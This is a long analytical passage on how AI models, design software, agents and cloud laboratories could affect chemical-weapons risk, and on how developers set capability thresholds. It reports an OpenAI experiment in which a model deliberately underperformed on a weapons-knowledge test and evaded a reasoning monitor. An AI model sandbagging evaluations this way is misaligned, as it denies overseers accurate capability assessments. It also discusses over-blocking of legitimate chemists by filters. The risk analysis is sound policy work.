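Parts of this argument apply less well to chemistry. Living organisms are sensitive to handling in ways that most chemicals are not, and Danzig's comparison suggests that trained chemists can rely more on written methods. The Soviet factory was also trying to produce a military weapon, while a criminal might settle for something much cruder. The points about scale-up, secrecy and beginners who can't recognise bad advice apply more easily.

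### The self-taught attacker

In *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, a RAND paper published on 31 December 2025, Brent and McKelvey challenge the idea that tacit knowledge offers much protection. *Tacit Knowledge and Biosecurity* (2026), a review of the paper, explains their reasoning. Tacit knowledge is whatever a technical project requires that people can't easily express, so once someone has expressed it, it is no longer tacit. Brent and McKelvey break it down into separate abilities and ask which of them a model could explain. These "elements of success" include acquiring materials and performing technical procedures.

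Brent and McKelvey's main example is a Norwegian ultranationalist who taught himself enough chemistry from online sources to build a bomb, which he used in 2011. He had no scientific training and no mentor. He took the project from first idea to use and kept notes on the problems he met. They judge his work more complex than the laboratory operations that researchers use with animal viruses.

They then questioned three models from 2024 about recovering a live virus from synthetic DNA and found their guidance accurate. An earlier version of the paper, *Contemporary AI foundation models increase biological weapons risk* (2025), adds that existing benchmarks overlook how AI can help skilled people as well as beginners.

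The bomber's case refutes the strongest claim about tacit knowledge, that nobody can acquire it without working beside an expert. But he also stressed in his notes that written instructions were not enough. He had to choose between alternatives and deal with unexpected failures, so he seems to have gained his skill in the usual way, through practice. He had no language model, so although one might have saved him time, the case can't show that it would have replaced the practice.

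We also can't learn much about the odds of success from one case. People who give up early rarely leave detailed notes, so nobody knows how many others tried something similar and failed. The three models' accurate answers are limited evidence too, because nobody followed them in a laboratory.

The biology trial, in which novices did bench work, supports both sides. Many of the novices never settled on the right DNA and a workable method, which better advice might have prevented. But more than half of those who settled on both still failed to finish.

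### From explosives to chemical weapons

For the planning and production steps, it is reasonable to compare the Norwegian case to chemical weapons, and it may apply more directly to them than to the biological weapons that Brent and McKelvey discuss. Making an explosive is closer to making a toxic chemical than to growing a virus. Both kinds of chemistry are dangerous to the maker, and patience and careful troubleshooting help with both.

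It is weaker for the others. Governments watch the ingredients of the most lethal chemical weapons especially closely. A toxic chemical also has to reach people in a harmful dose, whereas an explosive does its damage in one place and at once. His success therefore shows little about obtaining controlled materials and even less about release. The same man also advocated biological weapons, according to NTI's *Revisiting Aum Shinrikyo*, but no evidence emerged that he had obtained an agent or the ability to use one.

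Binder's records also suggest that attackers find CBRN attacks harder than conventional ones. In 32 known cases, plotters abandoned a CBRN plan, and in at least 12 of those they then turned to a conventional attack. The numbers are small, and the plotters may have had reasons other than difficulty. Still, it would be surprising for so many to switch if explosives were just as hard for them.

### When knowledge weakens controls

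In *The Sarin shortcut*, an opinion article in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, Jogalekar (2025) argues by contrast that lone actors have stayed away from nerve agents mainly because the controlled ingredients are scarce and closely watched, not because they lacked the chemistry. He expects controls based on fixed lists to fall behind AI tools, allowing knowledge to partly make up for a lack of access.

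Li and colleagues used a similar argument to defend the biology questions in WMDP against the objection that equipment and materials are the true bottleneck. They wrote that some kinds of knowledge help people get around this bottleneck and that automation and outsourcing may make it less important. If so, the steps in the chain are not independent, and a gain in knowledge could raise the chance of success at two or three of them at once.

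Jogalekar's account is hard to reconcile with Binder's finding that most of these attackers have little skill or experience in chemistry. Both could be partly right, because someone who lacks both materials and skill will fail for either reason. If materials are the main obstacle, up-to-date controls on them could offset much of what a model adds, but if skill is the main obstacle, the quality of the model's practical advice matters more.

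Avoiding one obstacle can make another worse. Unfamiliar methods have fewer published accounts of what goes wrong, and the language models tested on *onepot-Bench 0* predicted reaction outcomes only slightly better than chance. In the invented chain, doubling the chance of obtaining materials from 0.2 to 0.4 would leave the overall chance of success unchanged if it also halved the chance of production from 0.1 to 0.05. Jogalekar gives no example of an attacker who has benefited from such a trade-off.

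His conclusion is more cautious than his headline. He accepts that AI may not lead to basement laboratories that cause mass casualties, but thinks even a small rise in successful attempts could seriously disrupt a country's politics and society.

### Mass attacks, poisonings and bombs

The Belfer Center's *A Pre-mortem on The First Major AI-Enabled Terrorism Event* (October 2026) reports that developers and government institutes now treat a major AI-enabled cyber, biological or chemical attack as a credible concern. It makes nine falsifiable predictions about how the first such attack may occur. Most work on AI and chemical weapons uses a threat model (an account of who might do harm, and how) in which an attacker tries to kill many people at once.

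Smaller poisonings have more historical precedent. Binder's database of individual attackers, which goes back to 1932, includes 12 people who each carried out a plot that killed at least five people. Together they killed 203, an average of about 17 each. All 12 had criminal motives, and only one is known to have had an advanced education. Most such crimes would fall below the thresholds of 50 or 100 victims that some laws and company tests use.

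A separate set of 71 criminal events, mostly from 2014 to 2023, led to at least 64 deaths and 3,180 injuries. Individuals acting alone carried out 87 per cent of them. Binder also notes that insiders often took part, using access that came with their jobs. An attack on a few people may need no scale-up, and removing that step from the invented chain raises the overall chance from 0.0009 to 0.003.

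These figures are a good reason to pay more attention to small poisonings, but they don't show that AI makes them much more likely. Most of the 12 killers apparently managed without advanced training, so a model might not have helped them much. In the following invented example, one kind of attack causes more harm in total, but AI adds more harm through the other.

| | Mass attack | Small poisoning |
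|---|---|---|
| Attempts per year | 10 | 200 |
| Chance of success without a model | 0.0009 | 0.1 |
| Deaths per success | 1,000 | 2 |
| Expected deaths per year without a model | 9 | 40 |
| Increase in the chance of success with a model | 5 times | 1.1 times |
| Added deaths per year | 36 | 4 |

The order depends on the size of the uplift. If a model made mass attacks only 1.4 times as likely to succeed, it would add 3.6 deaths a year from them, slightly fewer than it would add from poisonings. A model could also encourage poisoning attempts by people who would otherwise never have tried, and because each attempt is so likely to succeed, even a modest rise in attempts would matter.

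Ryan Brobst of the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a US research institute, thinks the debate gives too much weight to CBRN weapons. In *Overlooking the obvious* (Breaking Defense, 2026), he points out that terrorists already kill thousands of people every year with guns and explosives. He writes that technical incompetence and poor logistics are major causes of failed attacks, and that AI can help attackers with both. He cites reports that Islamic State and Boko Haram have already used AI to plan attacks and design explosives.

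Such reports show that attackers use the technology, but not that they would have failed without it. Brobst's argument about frequency is stronger. Conventional attacks need fewer controlled materials and unusual skills, so a small improvement would apply to many more attempts. He wants developers to give conventional weapons about as much importance as CBRN threats and to weigh each threat's probability as well as its magnitude.

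## Molecular design software, AI agents and automated laboratories

Chemistry benchmarks measure what a language model can tell someone. Chemists also use software that designs molecules, plans how to make them or runs experiments, and some of this software contains no language model. These systems can do part of a step themselves rather than only advise a person on it. A rise in benchmark scores could therefore understate the growth in hazard if models also gain better tools, or overstate it if the tools were available anyway.

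### Inventing toxic molecules

A generative model for chemistry generates new molecular structures. A second model predicts the properties of each one, and the software uses these predictions to guide the next round. Drug companies normally set the software to reward a predicted medical effect and penalise predicted toxicity.

In 2020, the organisers of a Swiss conference on chemical and biological weapons asked Collaborations Pharmaceuticals, an American drug company, to speak about how its technology might be misused. Fabio Urbina and colleagues had the company's software favour toxicity instead of avoiding it. The software generated 40,000 molecules in less than six hours on a 2015 Mac, according to Scientific American's *AI Drug Discovery Systems Might Be Repurposed to Make Chemical Weapons*. They included the nerve agent VX, other known chemical weapons and many new structures that the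 software predicted to be more toxic than VX. The team did not narrow down the list, or make or test any of the molecules. It published a commentary in 2022.

The study shows how easily someone can redirect such software, but it does not show that the new molecules are as toxic as predicted. *Drugging the Undruggable in Oncology*, a review of computational drug design, makes the same distinction. Urbina told Chemistry World that the known weapons in the results suggested the search was in the right area, but that some predictions would be false positives.

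Even an accurate predictor can produce mostly false positives when it looks for something rare. The OPCW working group on AI cites toxicity models with an average balanced accuracy of 87 per cent across nine kinds of test. Balanced accuracy is the average of two shares: the toxic chemicals that a model correctly flags and the non-toxic ones that it correctly clears. Suppose that both shares are 87 per cent, and that 1 per cent of 40,000 candidates are truly as toxic as the software's user hopes:

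**correct flags = 400 × 0.87 = 348**

**false flags = 39,600 × 0.13 = 5,148**

Only about 6 per cent of the flags would be correct. If 10 per cent of the candidates were that toxic, the figure would be 43 per cent. Real predictions could be less accurate, because a new structure may differ from anything in the model's training data, and ranking the most toxic chemicals is harder than separating toxic from non-toxic ones.

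Most of the work remains even after a correct prediction. In *Security challenges by AI-assisted protein design*, the security scholar Margaret Kosal describes a huge gap between predicting a structure and making, confirming and characterising the substance. She adds that a chemical is harder to make and handle safely when nobody has studied its properties. A novice would face this difficulty in addition to the usual ones.

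It is also unclear why most attackers would want a new molecule. *Assessing emerging technologies from an arms control perspective* (Brackmann, Gemünden and colleagues, 2022) calls the study a wake-up call but points out that known agents are easier to pursue than new ones. The chemist Jeffrey Kovac told Chemistry World that existing chemical weapons are already so toxic that a more toxic one might make no qualitative difference. *A different shade of grey* (von Csefalvay, 2022), a reply to the study, similarly remarks that the world already has enough chemical warfare agents.

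These objections are strongest for small groups. A state with trained chemists might want a substance that others do not yet control or know how to detect, and it would have the resources to make and test many candidates. Design software therefore probably gives the most help to those who are already the most capable. It also helps defenders, who can use the same models to predict the toxicity, vapour pressure and instrument readings of chemicals that nobody has measured.

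### Making the data less useful for weapons

Urbina and colleagues proposed screening users before giving them access to sensitive models, data or code. They also suggested offering a model through a controlled connection that limits what each user can request. Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, who stresses the practical barriers to weapons work, told Scientific American that regulation could be premature without evidence that the technology makes weapons easier to develop.

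Access controls on existing models don't stop people from building their own with public data. Campbell, Herington and White (2026), in *Censoring chemical data to mitigate dual use risk*, therefore looked at protecting the data itself. The obvious method is to remove the most sensitive entries, but they found that a model can still extrapolate from what remains. They tried adding random errors to the sensitive entries instead. The effect shows up in the two parts of a model's expected error:

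**expected squared error = bias² + variance**

Bias is how far the average prediction is from the truth, and variance is how much the predictions change when the model learns from a different sample of data. Suppose the true value for a molecule is 8, and models trained on different noisy samples predict 6 on average, with a standard deviation of 3. The expected squared error is the squared bias plus the variance, 2² + 3², or 13. Errors in the recorded property mainly increase the variance, while errors in the description of the molecule also increase the bias.

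Campbell and colleagues tested the method on artificial data and on measurements of how readily molecules dissolve in fats, so its value for toxicity data is still unproven. The method would also make toxicity predictions least reliable for the most dangerous compounds, which honest chemists use those predictions to avoid. Campbell and colleagues intend it to hinder misuse by individuals and small groups, since a state could collect its own data.

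### Working backwards from a target

Retrosynthesis software starts with a molecule that a chemist wants and works backwards to simpler materials. It looks for a known type of reaction that could produce the molecule, then repeats the process for that reaction's starting materials until it reaches materials that the chemist can obtain.

The number of possible routes grows quickly with each step. If there are 50 plausible ways to take apart the molecule at each of five steps, there are 50⁵, or more than 300 million, routes. AI helps by using large collections of past reactions to learn which options are worth exploring. This can save experienced chemists a lot of searching, and it gives less experienced ones options they might never have considered.

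The output is still only a plan. If each of five reactions has an 80 per cent chance of working as proposed, the whole route has about a 33 per cent chance of working without changes. If it fails, someone has to find out which step failed and why. *onepot-Bench 0* showed that software trained on the right experimental data can predict such failures better than language models can. A language model's benchmark score is a poor guide to what its user can plan, because the user may also have separate software that predicts failures much better.

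The OPCW group found that some vendors offer these planning tools through a website or programming interface, while others sell software that companies run internally. Researchers also publish open-source tools that anyone can install, and some automated laboratories include planning software in their systems. Vendors vary in how thoroughly they verify who their customers are, and some do little or no checking.

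Recommendation 4 of the group's March 2026 report asks the OPCW's staff to keep an up-to-date list of vendors, with special attention to tools that the public can use without verification. The staff would also tell these companies about the risks and encourage them to adopt safeguards. The report mentions three possible measures:

- checking a user's identity and, where appropriate, affiliation and purpose;
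- filtering requests for prohibited or especially hazardous chemicals;
- testing a model for dangerous capabilities before release.

The first two work best when the vendor runs the software on its own computers. Once someone downloads an open-source tool, its developer usually cannot see the requests or withdraw access. The OPCW could learn from a list of vendors that such a tool exists, but not who uses it or for what. Pre-release testing matters more for these tools because it may be the last opportunity to prevent harm.

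### Language models that use tools

An AI agent is a language model that can choose a program, run it, read the result and decide what to do next. In chemistry, this lets the model use software for tasks it does badly on its own, such as converting a molecule's name into a structure. The user no longer needs to know which program to use or how to operate it.

ChemCrow and Coscientist, both from 2023, were early AI agents for chemistry based on OpenAI's GPT-4. ChemCrow had 18 tools, including ones that looked up molecules, planned syntheses and checked for controlled chemicals. It planned the synthesis of an insect repellent and three catalysts, and a remote robotic laboratory made them. Coscientist read equipment manuals, wrote code for laboratory robots and carried out two standard types of reaction. People still moved sample plates between machines but did not make the experimental decisions.

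These results showed that a language model could connect planning to physical work, but only for harmless chemistry that suited the equipment. Baranwal and Vyas found that ChemCrow did slightly worse than GPT-4o alone on examination questions, but its developers reported that chemists preferred its answers to those of GPT-4 alone on practical tasks. When the developers had GPT-4 judge the answers, it tended to rate its own fluent answers higher, including some with chemical errors. A textbook benchmark or an unreliable judge could therefore miss much of what tools add.

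Tools and agents have since become easier to obtain. In May 2025, FutureHouse, the organisation behind ether0, put Phoenix, a successor to ChemCrow, online and warned that it had tested Phoenix less thoroughly than its other agents. General-purpose models now do some of the same work without a specialised agent. In Anthropic's July 2026 organic chemistry test, for example, the Claude models could run code and install software libraries.

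Some agents also direct long series of experiments. In February 2026, OpenAI and Ginkgo Bioworks, a biotechnology company, reported that GPT-5 had designed about 36,000 reactions for Ginkgo's automated laboratory and reduced the cost of producing a protein by 40 per cent. Protein production is a biological process with an easily measured result, and the laboratory was already set up for it. The result is good evidence that a model can improve a working process, but it does not show that a model can fix an unfamiliar chemical reaction that is failing.

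The OPCW group goes further. It writes that agents can coordinate several stages of design and optimisation, pursue a broad goal for a long time and explore several strategies at once, with little human guidance. It gives no success rates for this work, which makes the practical significance hard to judge, since long tasks leave many chances for error. If an agent gets each of 20 steps right 95 per cent of the time and cannot recover from a mistake, its chance of finishing is:

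**0.95²⁰ ≈ 0.36**

A three-point gain in accuracy per step, from 95 to 98 per cent, might look trivial on a benchmark of single questions, but it would nearly double the chance of completing the whole task, to about 0.67. Better error correction could also raise that chance without improving the model's first answers. Conversely, an agent could become better at planning without completing the task more often, if it keeps failing at a step that the benchmark does not test.

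### Laboratories at a distance

In a cloud laboratory, a customer writes instructions for an experiment, and robots carry them out at the operator's site. The customer receives the data without having to handle the materials or own the equipment. *Cloud labs and remote research aren't the future of science* (Ireland, 2022) described two American companies, Emerald and Strateos, as the first laboratories that would in theory let anyone with a laptop and a credit card use a full range of chemicals and instruments.

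A self-driving laboratory also chooses the next experiment. After each reaction, it measures the result, updates a statistical model and uses it to pick the next set of conditions. If a reaction has four settings with five possible values each, testing every combination would take 625 (5⁴) experiments, but a self-driving laboratory might find good conditions in a few dozen. Some self-driving laboratories can also be accessed remotely.

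Few cloud laboratories seem to exist. The OPCW group cites a RAND paper from April 2025 that identified 15 organisations, though the group also says public information about their number and type is limited. The count depends on the definition. *No, there are not hundreds of cloud labs in biology*, a post that disputes inflated estimates, quotes a US government definition under which a cloud laboratory must be highly automated, have diverse capabilities and let users operate it remotely through software. That definition would exclude a company that does experiments for customers by hand, or a robot that performs only one kind of test.

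Having only a small number of cloud laboratories makes oversight more practical, since a government or the OPCW could speak to every operator. The number is a poorer guide to how many people have access, because one laboratory can serve customers around the world. SIPRI (2025), the Stockholm peace research institute, lists cloud laboratories among the new businesses that make export controls harder to apply. An operator may send a customer technical data as well as physical samples, and companies new to this work may not know which rules cover them.

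In 2024, the US Department of Homeland Security judged that access to a laboratory was still a hurdle for would-be attackers but that cloud laboratories could let them develop weapon components unnoticed, according to Defense One's *DHS details how AI could amplify biological, chemical threats* (2024). This is a projection rather than a reported case. Cloud laboratories may also help attackers less than their convenience suggests, because the operator decides which materials and procedures to allow, records each job and may stop one that looks dangerous. The equipment is also designed to run many small experiments rather than to produce larger quantities.

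Forecasts about new equipment can also be wrong. Brackmann and colleagues recall early fears that 3D printing would let people make equipment for chemical or biological weapons and so avoid export controls. By 2022, the technology had not developed as feared. Automated laboratories may turn out differently because they can already run real chemical experiments, but a successful research project does not show how quickly they will become cheap or common.

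### Less skill and fewer warning signs

The OPCW group concludes that AI and automation could reduce reliance on tacit knowledge. Software can take over route planning, the choice of conditions and repeated optimisation. Robots can do some of a chemist's manual work.

Its 15 members worked from published research and 26 presentations, and they did not measure how much less skill a user needs. Much of the research they cite comes from experts who built or reviewed these systems, and some of it concerns synthetic biology. Automation may also shift the need for skill to other tasks. Someone has to maintain the robots, write instructions that suit them and notice when an instrument gives a false reading. Customers of a cloud laboratory can rely on its staff for this work, but a person with a private automated laboratory cannot.

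Remote work could also weaken traditional warning signs. Authorities have often looked for unusual purchases of chemicals or equipment, but someone who designs an experiment at home and has a company perform it with its own supplies may buy nothing suspicious. The group therefore suggests also looking for digital signs, such as repeated high-risk requests or attempts to hide the user's identity during sensitive work. These signs would produce false alarms, since pharmaceutical companies also study toxic compounds and keep their research confidential.

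In Recommendation 2, the group asks the OPCW to monitor automated laboratories formally and develop its own ability to assess them. It calls for regular contact with developers, periodic technical reviews and exercises based on realistic uses. It wants particular attention paid to how remote operation and the need for human expertise change over time. The proposals are advisory, and Hotchkiss and Mousannif say in *Temporary Working Group on Artificial Intelligence*, their slides on the report, that political considerations are for the OPCW's Director-General and member states.

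### Checks at access, ordering and execution

Even a capable AI agent depends on others for software, materials and laboratory space, and each provider has an opportunity to stop a harmful project.

| Point of control | Who can check | What they may see | Main limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access to software | Developer or vendor | The user and the requests | Little control over downloaded tools |
| Ordering materials | Supplier or licensing authority | The buyer and the purchase | May not know the wider plan |
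| Running the experiment | Cloud laboratory operator | The customer and the instructions | No role in private laboratories |

The operator of a cloud laboratory may be best placed to judge whether an experiment is safe, because it sees the instructions and holds the materials. It can do this without knowing whether the customer used AI to plan the experiment, so checks on execution depend less on how fast models improve than checks on a model's answers do.

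Several imperfect checks can be much stronger together. Suppose that the three checks miss 20, 10 and 30 per cent of harmful projects, and that their failures are independent:

**0.20 × 0.10 × 0.30 = 0.006**

Only 0.6 per cent of the harmful projects would pass all three checks if the checks failed independently, which is unlikely if every provider relies on the same list of controlled chemicals. If 5 per cent of harmful projects involved substances that none of the checks could detect, at least 5 per cent would get through, more than eight times as many. Providers would gain more from checking different things, such as the customer's identity, the stated purpose and the experiment itself, than from repeating the same check.

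### Testing the whole system

An evaluation of a whole system would give an agent its normal tools and measure how far it gets, including whether any check stops it. Coscientist's developers reported an early, limited test of this kind in a 2023 preprint. They asked the system to make 11 substances, all illegal drugs or chemical weapons. It offered a synthesis for four and refused the other seven, five of them only after searching for information about the substance. The search tool therefore contributed to the system's safeguards as well as its capability. The test involved only a few requests and an old model, and it did not establish whether the four syntheses would have worked.

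Newer tests cover parts of the problem. *ChemDeduce* only simulates its experiments, and *onepot-Bench 0* does not let models run any. Gray Swan measures how well models resist attack, but a model's refusal rate does not include orders that suppliers reject or jobs that laboratories cancel. Public results for complete systems are still scarce, so evaluators have to estimate the combined effect from separate tests.

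Evaluators could measure what the tools add by setting a harmless task and comparing people who use only a language model with people who use the same model plus planning software and an automated laboratory. A second test could check whether the vendor, supplier or laboratory stops requests for harmless substances that the evaluators have marked as forbidden. The exercises in Recommendation 2 would be a good place to try this, provided the operators agreed and a human supervisor could halt the work.

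## How developers and governments turn test results into risk decisions

A developer has to decide how to release a model before anyone has measured most of these effects. It tests the model, judges whether the model has reached a capability threshold, and then chooses safeguards. A capability threshold is a level of ability at which the developer has said it will add protections or limit release. At OpenAI and Anthropic, most of the tests that inform this judgement are about biology, so a rise in chemistry scores may not affect the decision.

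### What the thresholds describe

OpenAI and Anthropic each put chemical and biological weapons in one category with two thresholds. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) calls the thresholds High and Critical. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, which are one model with two levels of safeguards, calls them CB-1 and CB-2. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, published three weeks later, also uses CB-1 and CB-2.

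| | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Lower threshold | High: meaningful help for novices in creating known severe threats | CB-1: significant help for people with basic technical training in making and using weapons that could be catastrophic |
| Upper threshold | Critical: help for an expert in developing a highly dangerous new threat, or a full development cycle without human intervention | CB-2: a substitute for the scarce experts needed to develop new weapons |
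| Judgement in September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra: High, not Critical | Claude Opus 5.5: CB-1, not CB-2 |

These labels do not show whether a model reached them in chemistry or biology. Anthropic defines CB-1 in terms of "chemical and/or biological weapons", so a model that could help only with a pathogen would qualify.

Developers also differ in how much technical training they assume a model's user has. For Amazon's study, Gupta and colleagues required participants in the chemical arm to have passed at least one college-level course in chemistry or a related subject, but excluded anyone who had completed a degree in it. Anthropic gives an undergraduate science or engineering degree as an example of a basic technical background. A chemistry graduate would fit Anthropic's description but could not have joined Amazon's study. Amazon's finding of no material uplift in chemical planning therefore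 doesn't show that the model it tested would have stayed below Anthropic's CB-1 threshold.

### How GPT-6 Astra came to count as High

OpenAI thinks that laboratory skill, especially tacit knowledge and troubleshooting, is one of the main obstacles for novices. It runs four tests of these skills, all in biology, alongside expert probing and earlier laboratory studies. It set the thresholds for three of the tests at about the 80th percentile of expert scores, and the threshold for the tacit knowledge test at a consensus score for experts.

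| Test | Questions | OpenAI's line | Astra's score | Score with refusals counted as correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Virology troubleshooting | 322 | 31% | 55.8% | 63.1% |
| Errors in published protocols | 108 | 54% | 41.4% | 45.4% |
| Tacit knowledge | 60 | 80% | 63.3% | 90.0% |
| Errors in unpublished protocols | 156 | 36.4% | 48.4% | 63.5% |

The last column is an upper bound, because OpenAI assumes that Astra could have answered every question it refused or answered only in part. This matters most for tacit knowledge, where the assumption moves the score from below the line to above it. Astra got 38 of the 60 questions right, and OpenAI credited it with another 16. It would have needed 10 of those 16 to reach the line. It was right on 38 of the other 44 questions, so if it knew the refused material about as well, its true score would be:

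**38 ÷ 44 ≈ 86%**

The adjustment therefore looks reasonable here, although the refused questions may have been harder.

Three of the four adjusted scores were above their lines, and as a precaution, OpenAI treated Astra as High. It gives no rule for how many scores must exceed their lines. OpenAI suspects the tests of tacit knowledge and unpublished protocols are saturated and may retire them, which would leave one test above its line and one below. It says further laboratory studies with people could still change its conclusion.

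OpenAI uses four tests of biological design and prediction for the Critical threshold. In one, the model predicts whether altered viral shells will package successfully. Astra scored 0.528 on this test, below the cutoff of 0.600, and also missed the cutoffs on the other three. OpenAI set those three cutoffs with the help of a survey of 14 outside experts and calls them preliminary. It judged Astra to be below Critical for the whole category without publishing a test of whether the model could help an expert develop a new chemical weapon.

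### Anthropic's experts and comparisons

Anthropic asks chemists to assess at least some of its models. For Mythos 5.1, specialists in chemical and biological defence worked through catastrophic scenarios with a version of the model that had its trained refusals removed. They then rated its uplift on a scale from 0 (nothing beyond textbooks or a simple web search) to 4 (rare insights comparable to those of a world-leading expert). Anthropic reports that two chemistry experts found the model comparable to a knowledgeable specialist, which corresponds to a 3, and a third gave it a 0.

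Those three ratings have a median of 3 and a mean of 2, so the choice of average changes the result by a full step on a scale of five. The disagreement may reflect the scenarios, the experts' specialties or how well each expert used the model, but three people are too few to tell. The biology experts' median rating was 2.

No expert has yet rated a model at the level of a world-leading specialist, and Anthropic judged that Mythos 5.1 falls short of CB-2. Reviewers across both fields reported that it rarely produced new ideas, presented overoptimistic plans and sometimes misrepresented published findings. Some of its scaling calculations were off by a factor of ten, and some of its yield figures were guesses. Users who knew how to challenge the model caught more of these errors. Anthropic suspects that removing the refusals made some of the weaknesses worse, which slightly lowers its confidence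 that the model falls short of CB-2.

No single score would have reversed this decision. Anthropic would presumably need to see experts rate the model higher and these weaknesses fade. For CB-1, new results matter even less. Anthropic says it is hard to be fully confident that any model passes that threshold, but it has treated earlier, weaker models as if they had. A more capable model inherits the label and the protections that go with it:

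- filters that work in real time, with exemptions for approved users;
- rewards for people who report ways around the safeguards;
- monitoring for threats and plans for a rapid response;
- security against theft of the model's files.

Anthropic often makes risk decisions by comparing a new model with an earlier one. When it released Claude Opus 5 in July 2026, it ran only automated tests for this category, all of them biological, because it judged that the model did not go beyond Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic says it did no dedicated chemical weapons red-teaming, in which testers probe a model for dangerous abilities. But Opus 5 slightly outscored Mythos 5 on Anthropic's own organic chemistry test. Although the lead is too small to show that Opus 5 is better at chemistry, it is a reason to check chemistry separately before relying on the comparison.

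In *Claude Opus 5*, the blogger thezvi accepts the general logic of such comparisons but asks why Fable 5 needs stricter biology filters than Opus 5 if the two are so close. He reports Anthropic's explanation that Opus 5 wastes effort checking its own work and overcomplicates tasks. Anthropic again found only modest differences between Opus 5.5 and the previous leading model, this time Mythos 5.1, but applied the stricter biological safeguards to Opus 5.5.

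The wording of CB-2 has also changed. ConductAtlas' *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification*, a third-party record of policy changes, says the older version concerned assistance to "moderately resourced expert-backed teams", while the newer one requires that a model be able to stand in for world-leading specialists. According to ConductAtlas, Anthropic calls this a clarification, though Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists an "updated threshold" for novel weapons among its policy changes.

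In June 2026, Anthropic wrote that Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors, but judged that it did not cross CB-2. A model can help an expert team a great deal without replacing its best member, so the same evidence might have met the older wording of the threshold.

### A fixed score line

Amazon and some researchers try to settle such questions in advance. Gupta and colleagues divided the language of safety frameworks into separate criteria for who the users are, which attacks count and how large an improvement must be. They then applied numerical rules to the results. A cheaper alternative to a human study of this kind is to set a threshold on a benchmark. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* sets a separate threshold for hazardous chemical knowledge. According to osint4cbrne, it is based on the expert baseline on WMDP-Chemistry,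 43.3 per cent.

A threshold like this is easy to apply, and outsiders can check it. Once a developer has published it, the developer can't easily change it after seeing an inconvenient result. It also requires the developer to assess chemistry, which a joint category does not.

The threshold is too low. After a correction for guessing, it corresponds to knowing only about a quarter of the answers, and every Grok model for which xAI has published a score since August 2025 is far above it. It therefore can't distinguish these models from one another or from a much more dangerous future model. Raising it to 90 per cent would not help much, because a nearly perfect score on a knowledge test still wouldn't show whether people can use what the model tells them.

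A model can also score below its ability by deliberately underperforming. When OpenAI instructed Astra to do this on WMDP questions, its accuracy fell from 84.8 to 68.9 per cent. When OpenAI also told it to avoid detection, a monitor that read only the model's written reasoning caught fewer than 11 per cent of the deliberate mistakes. Both scores are above a threshold of 43.3 per cent, but the drop would have put Astra below a threshold of 75 per cent. The experiment shows that Astra can underperform when instructed to, but not that it would do so unprompted.

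These problems are less serious if crossing the threshold only triggers further testing. A low threshold is useful for deciding when to test further, because it flags models early and a false alarm leads only to an extra study, but it is a poor basis for declaring a model safe or dangerous.

### "Cannot rule out"

The alternative is to add protections unless the evidence shows that they are unnecessary. Anthropic's 2025 *System card* for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 describes an early example. Anthropic could not rule out that Opus 4 had reached the level that called for its stricter ASL-3 safeguards, so it released the model with them. The threat models behind that decision focused on biology.

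The trial of novices in a biology laboratory, with its 95 per cent interval from 0.24 to 2.62 for the risk ratio, shows how much depends on which side has to prove its case. If a developer had set its threshold at a doubling of success, two reasonable rules would give opposite answers:

| Rule | Condition for adding safeguards | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Act when the evidence shows a doubling | Whole interval above 2 | No safeguards |
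| Act unless the evidence rules out a doubling | Any part of the interval above 2 | Safeguards |

If safeguards are required only after a study proves danger, a developer that wants to avoid them benefits from running small, weak studies, because these rarely prove anything. Under the precautionary rule, which requires safeguards until a dangerous effect is ruled out, the same developer has to pay for a study large enough to rule one out. This is a good argument for the precautionary rule in chemistry, where no comparable trial appears to exist and danger is unproven mostly because little testing has been done.

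The objection is that nobody can rule out every danger. Taken literally, the rule would justify any protection for any model. A developer can avoid this by comparing the cost of the safeguards with the harm they would prevent if the model really were dangerous. Safeguards are then worthwhile when:

**chance that the model is dangerous > cost of safeguards ÷ harm they would prevent**

If safeguards impose a burden of 1 unit and would prevent 50 units of harm from a model with a dangerous capability, they are worthwhile when the chance that the model has the capability is above 2 per cent. If they would prevent only 5 units, the chance has to be above 20 per cent. When a developer says only that it "cannot rule out" a capability, it leaves out these quantities, so readers can't tell whether it thinks the chance is 2 per cent or 60 per cent.

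*Section 2*, a summary of Anthropic's evaluations of Claude Mythos Preview, says that the policy the company adopted in February 2026 puts less emphasis on whether a model has crossed a threshold and more on overall risk. This approach lets developers consider evidence that no single threshold captures, but it also makes it harder for outsiders to say that a developer has broken its own rules.

### What precaution costs chemists

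Because harmful requests are rare, most of the requests that even an accurate filter blocks are harmless. If ten out of a million requests came from would-be attackers, a filter that wrongly blocked 1 per cent of harmless requests would block about 10,000 harmless requests and at most ten from attackers.

*Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Anthropic cut the number of biology requests that Claude Fable 5 blocks by about 85 per cent to reduce false positives. In the imaginary case, a reduction of that size would lower the number of honest users blocked from about 10,000 to 1,500. But Anthropic continued to bar dual-use work, including toxicology, so a chemist who studies how poisons act may have gained little.

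Verified access is meant to help researchers when safeguards block their legitimate work. Help Net Security's *Claude Opus 5.5 cuts costs and adds safeguards for autonomous AI* (2026) says that organisations can apply to Anthropic's Life Sciences Verification Program if the safeguards interfere with their biological research. This favours researchers at established institutions over students and independent chemists, who may find it harder to prove that their work is legitimate.

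### Biology as a stand-in for chemistry

OpenAI says it prioritizes biological tests and uses them as indicators for the whole biological and chemical category because it considers biological threats potentially more severe. There is also a practical case for this, since testers, specialists and time before a release are all scarce.

Using one threshold for both chemistry and biology can also be the cautious choice. AISI's results suggest that in 2025 the best models outperformed experts by more in biology than in chemistry. If models reach dangerous levels in biology first, a joint threshold triggers protections for chemistry earlier than a separate one would.

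In *Mind the Chemical Gap*, osint4cbrne replies that biology can stand in for chemistry only until the two fields diverge. Chemical weapons need different materials from biological ones, come from different supply chains and leave different traces. A threshold based on biology could therefore miss a rise in chemical capability. A test about viruses also won't show whether a model can help with scaling up a reaction or purifying an unstable product.

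osint4cbrne presents the OPCW group's March 2026 report on AI as the first acknowledgement of this problem at treaty level. The article's evidence for that is weak. It quotes what it calls independent commentary on the report, but its source note dates the commentary to November 2025, about four months before the report came out. The criticism is better credited to osint4cbrne and that commentary than to the OPCW.

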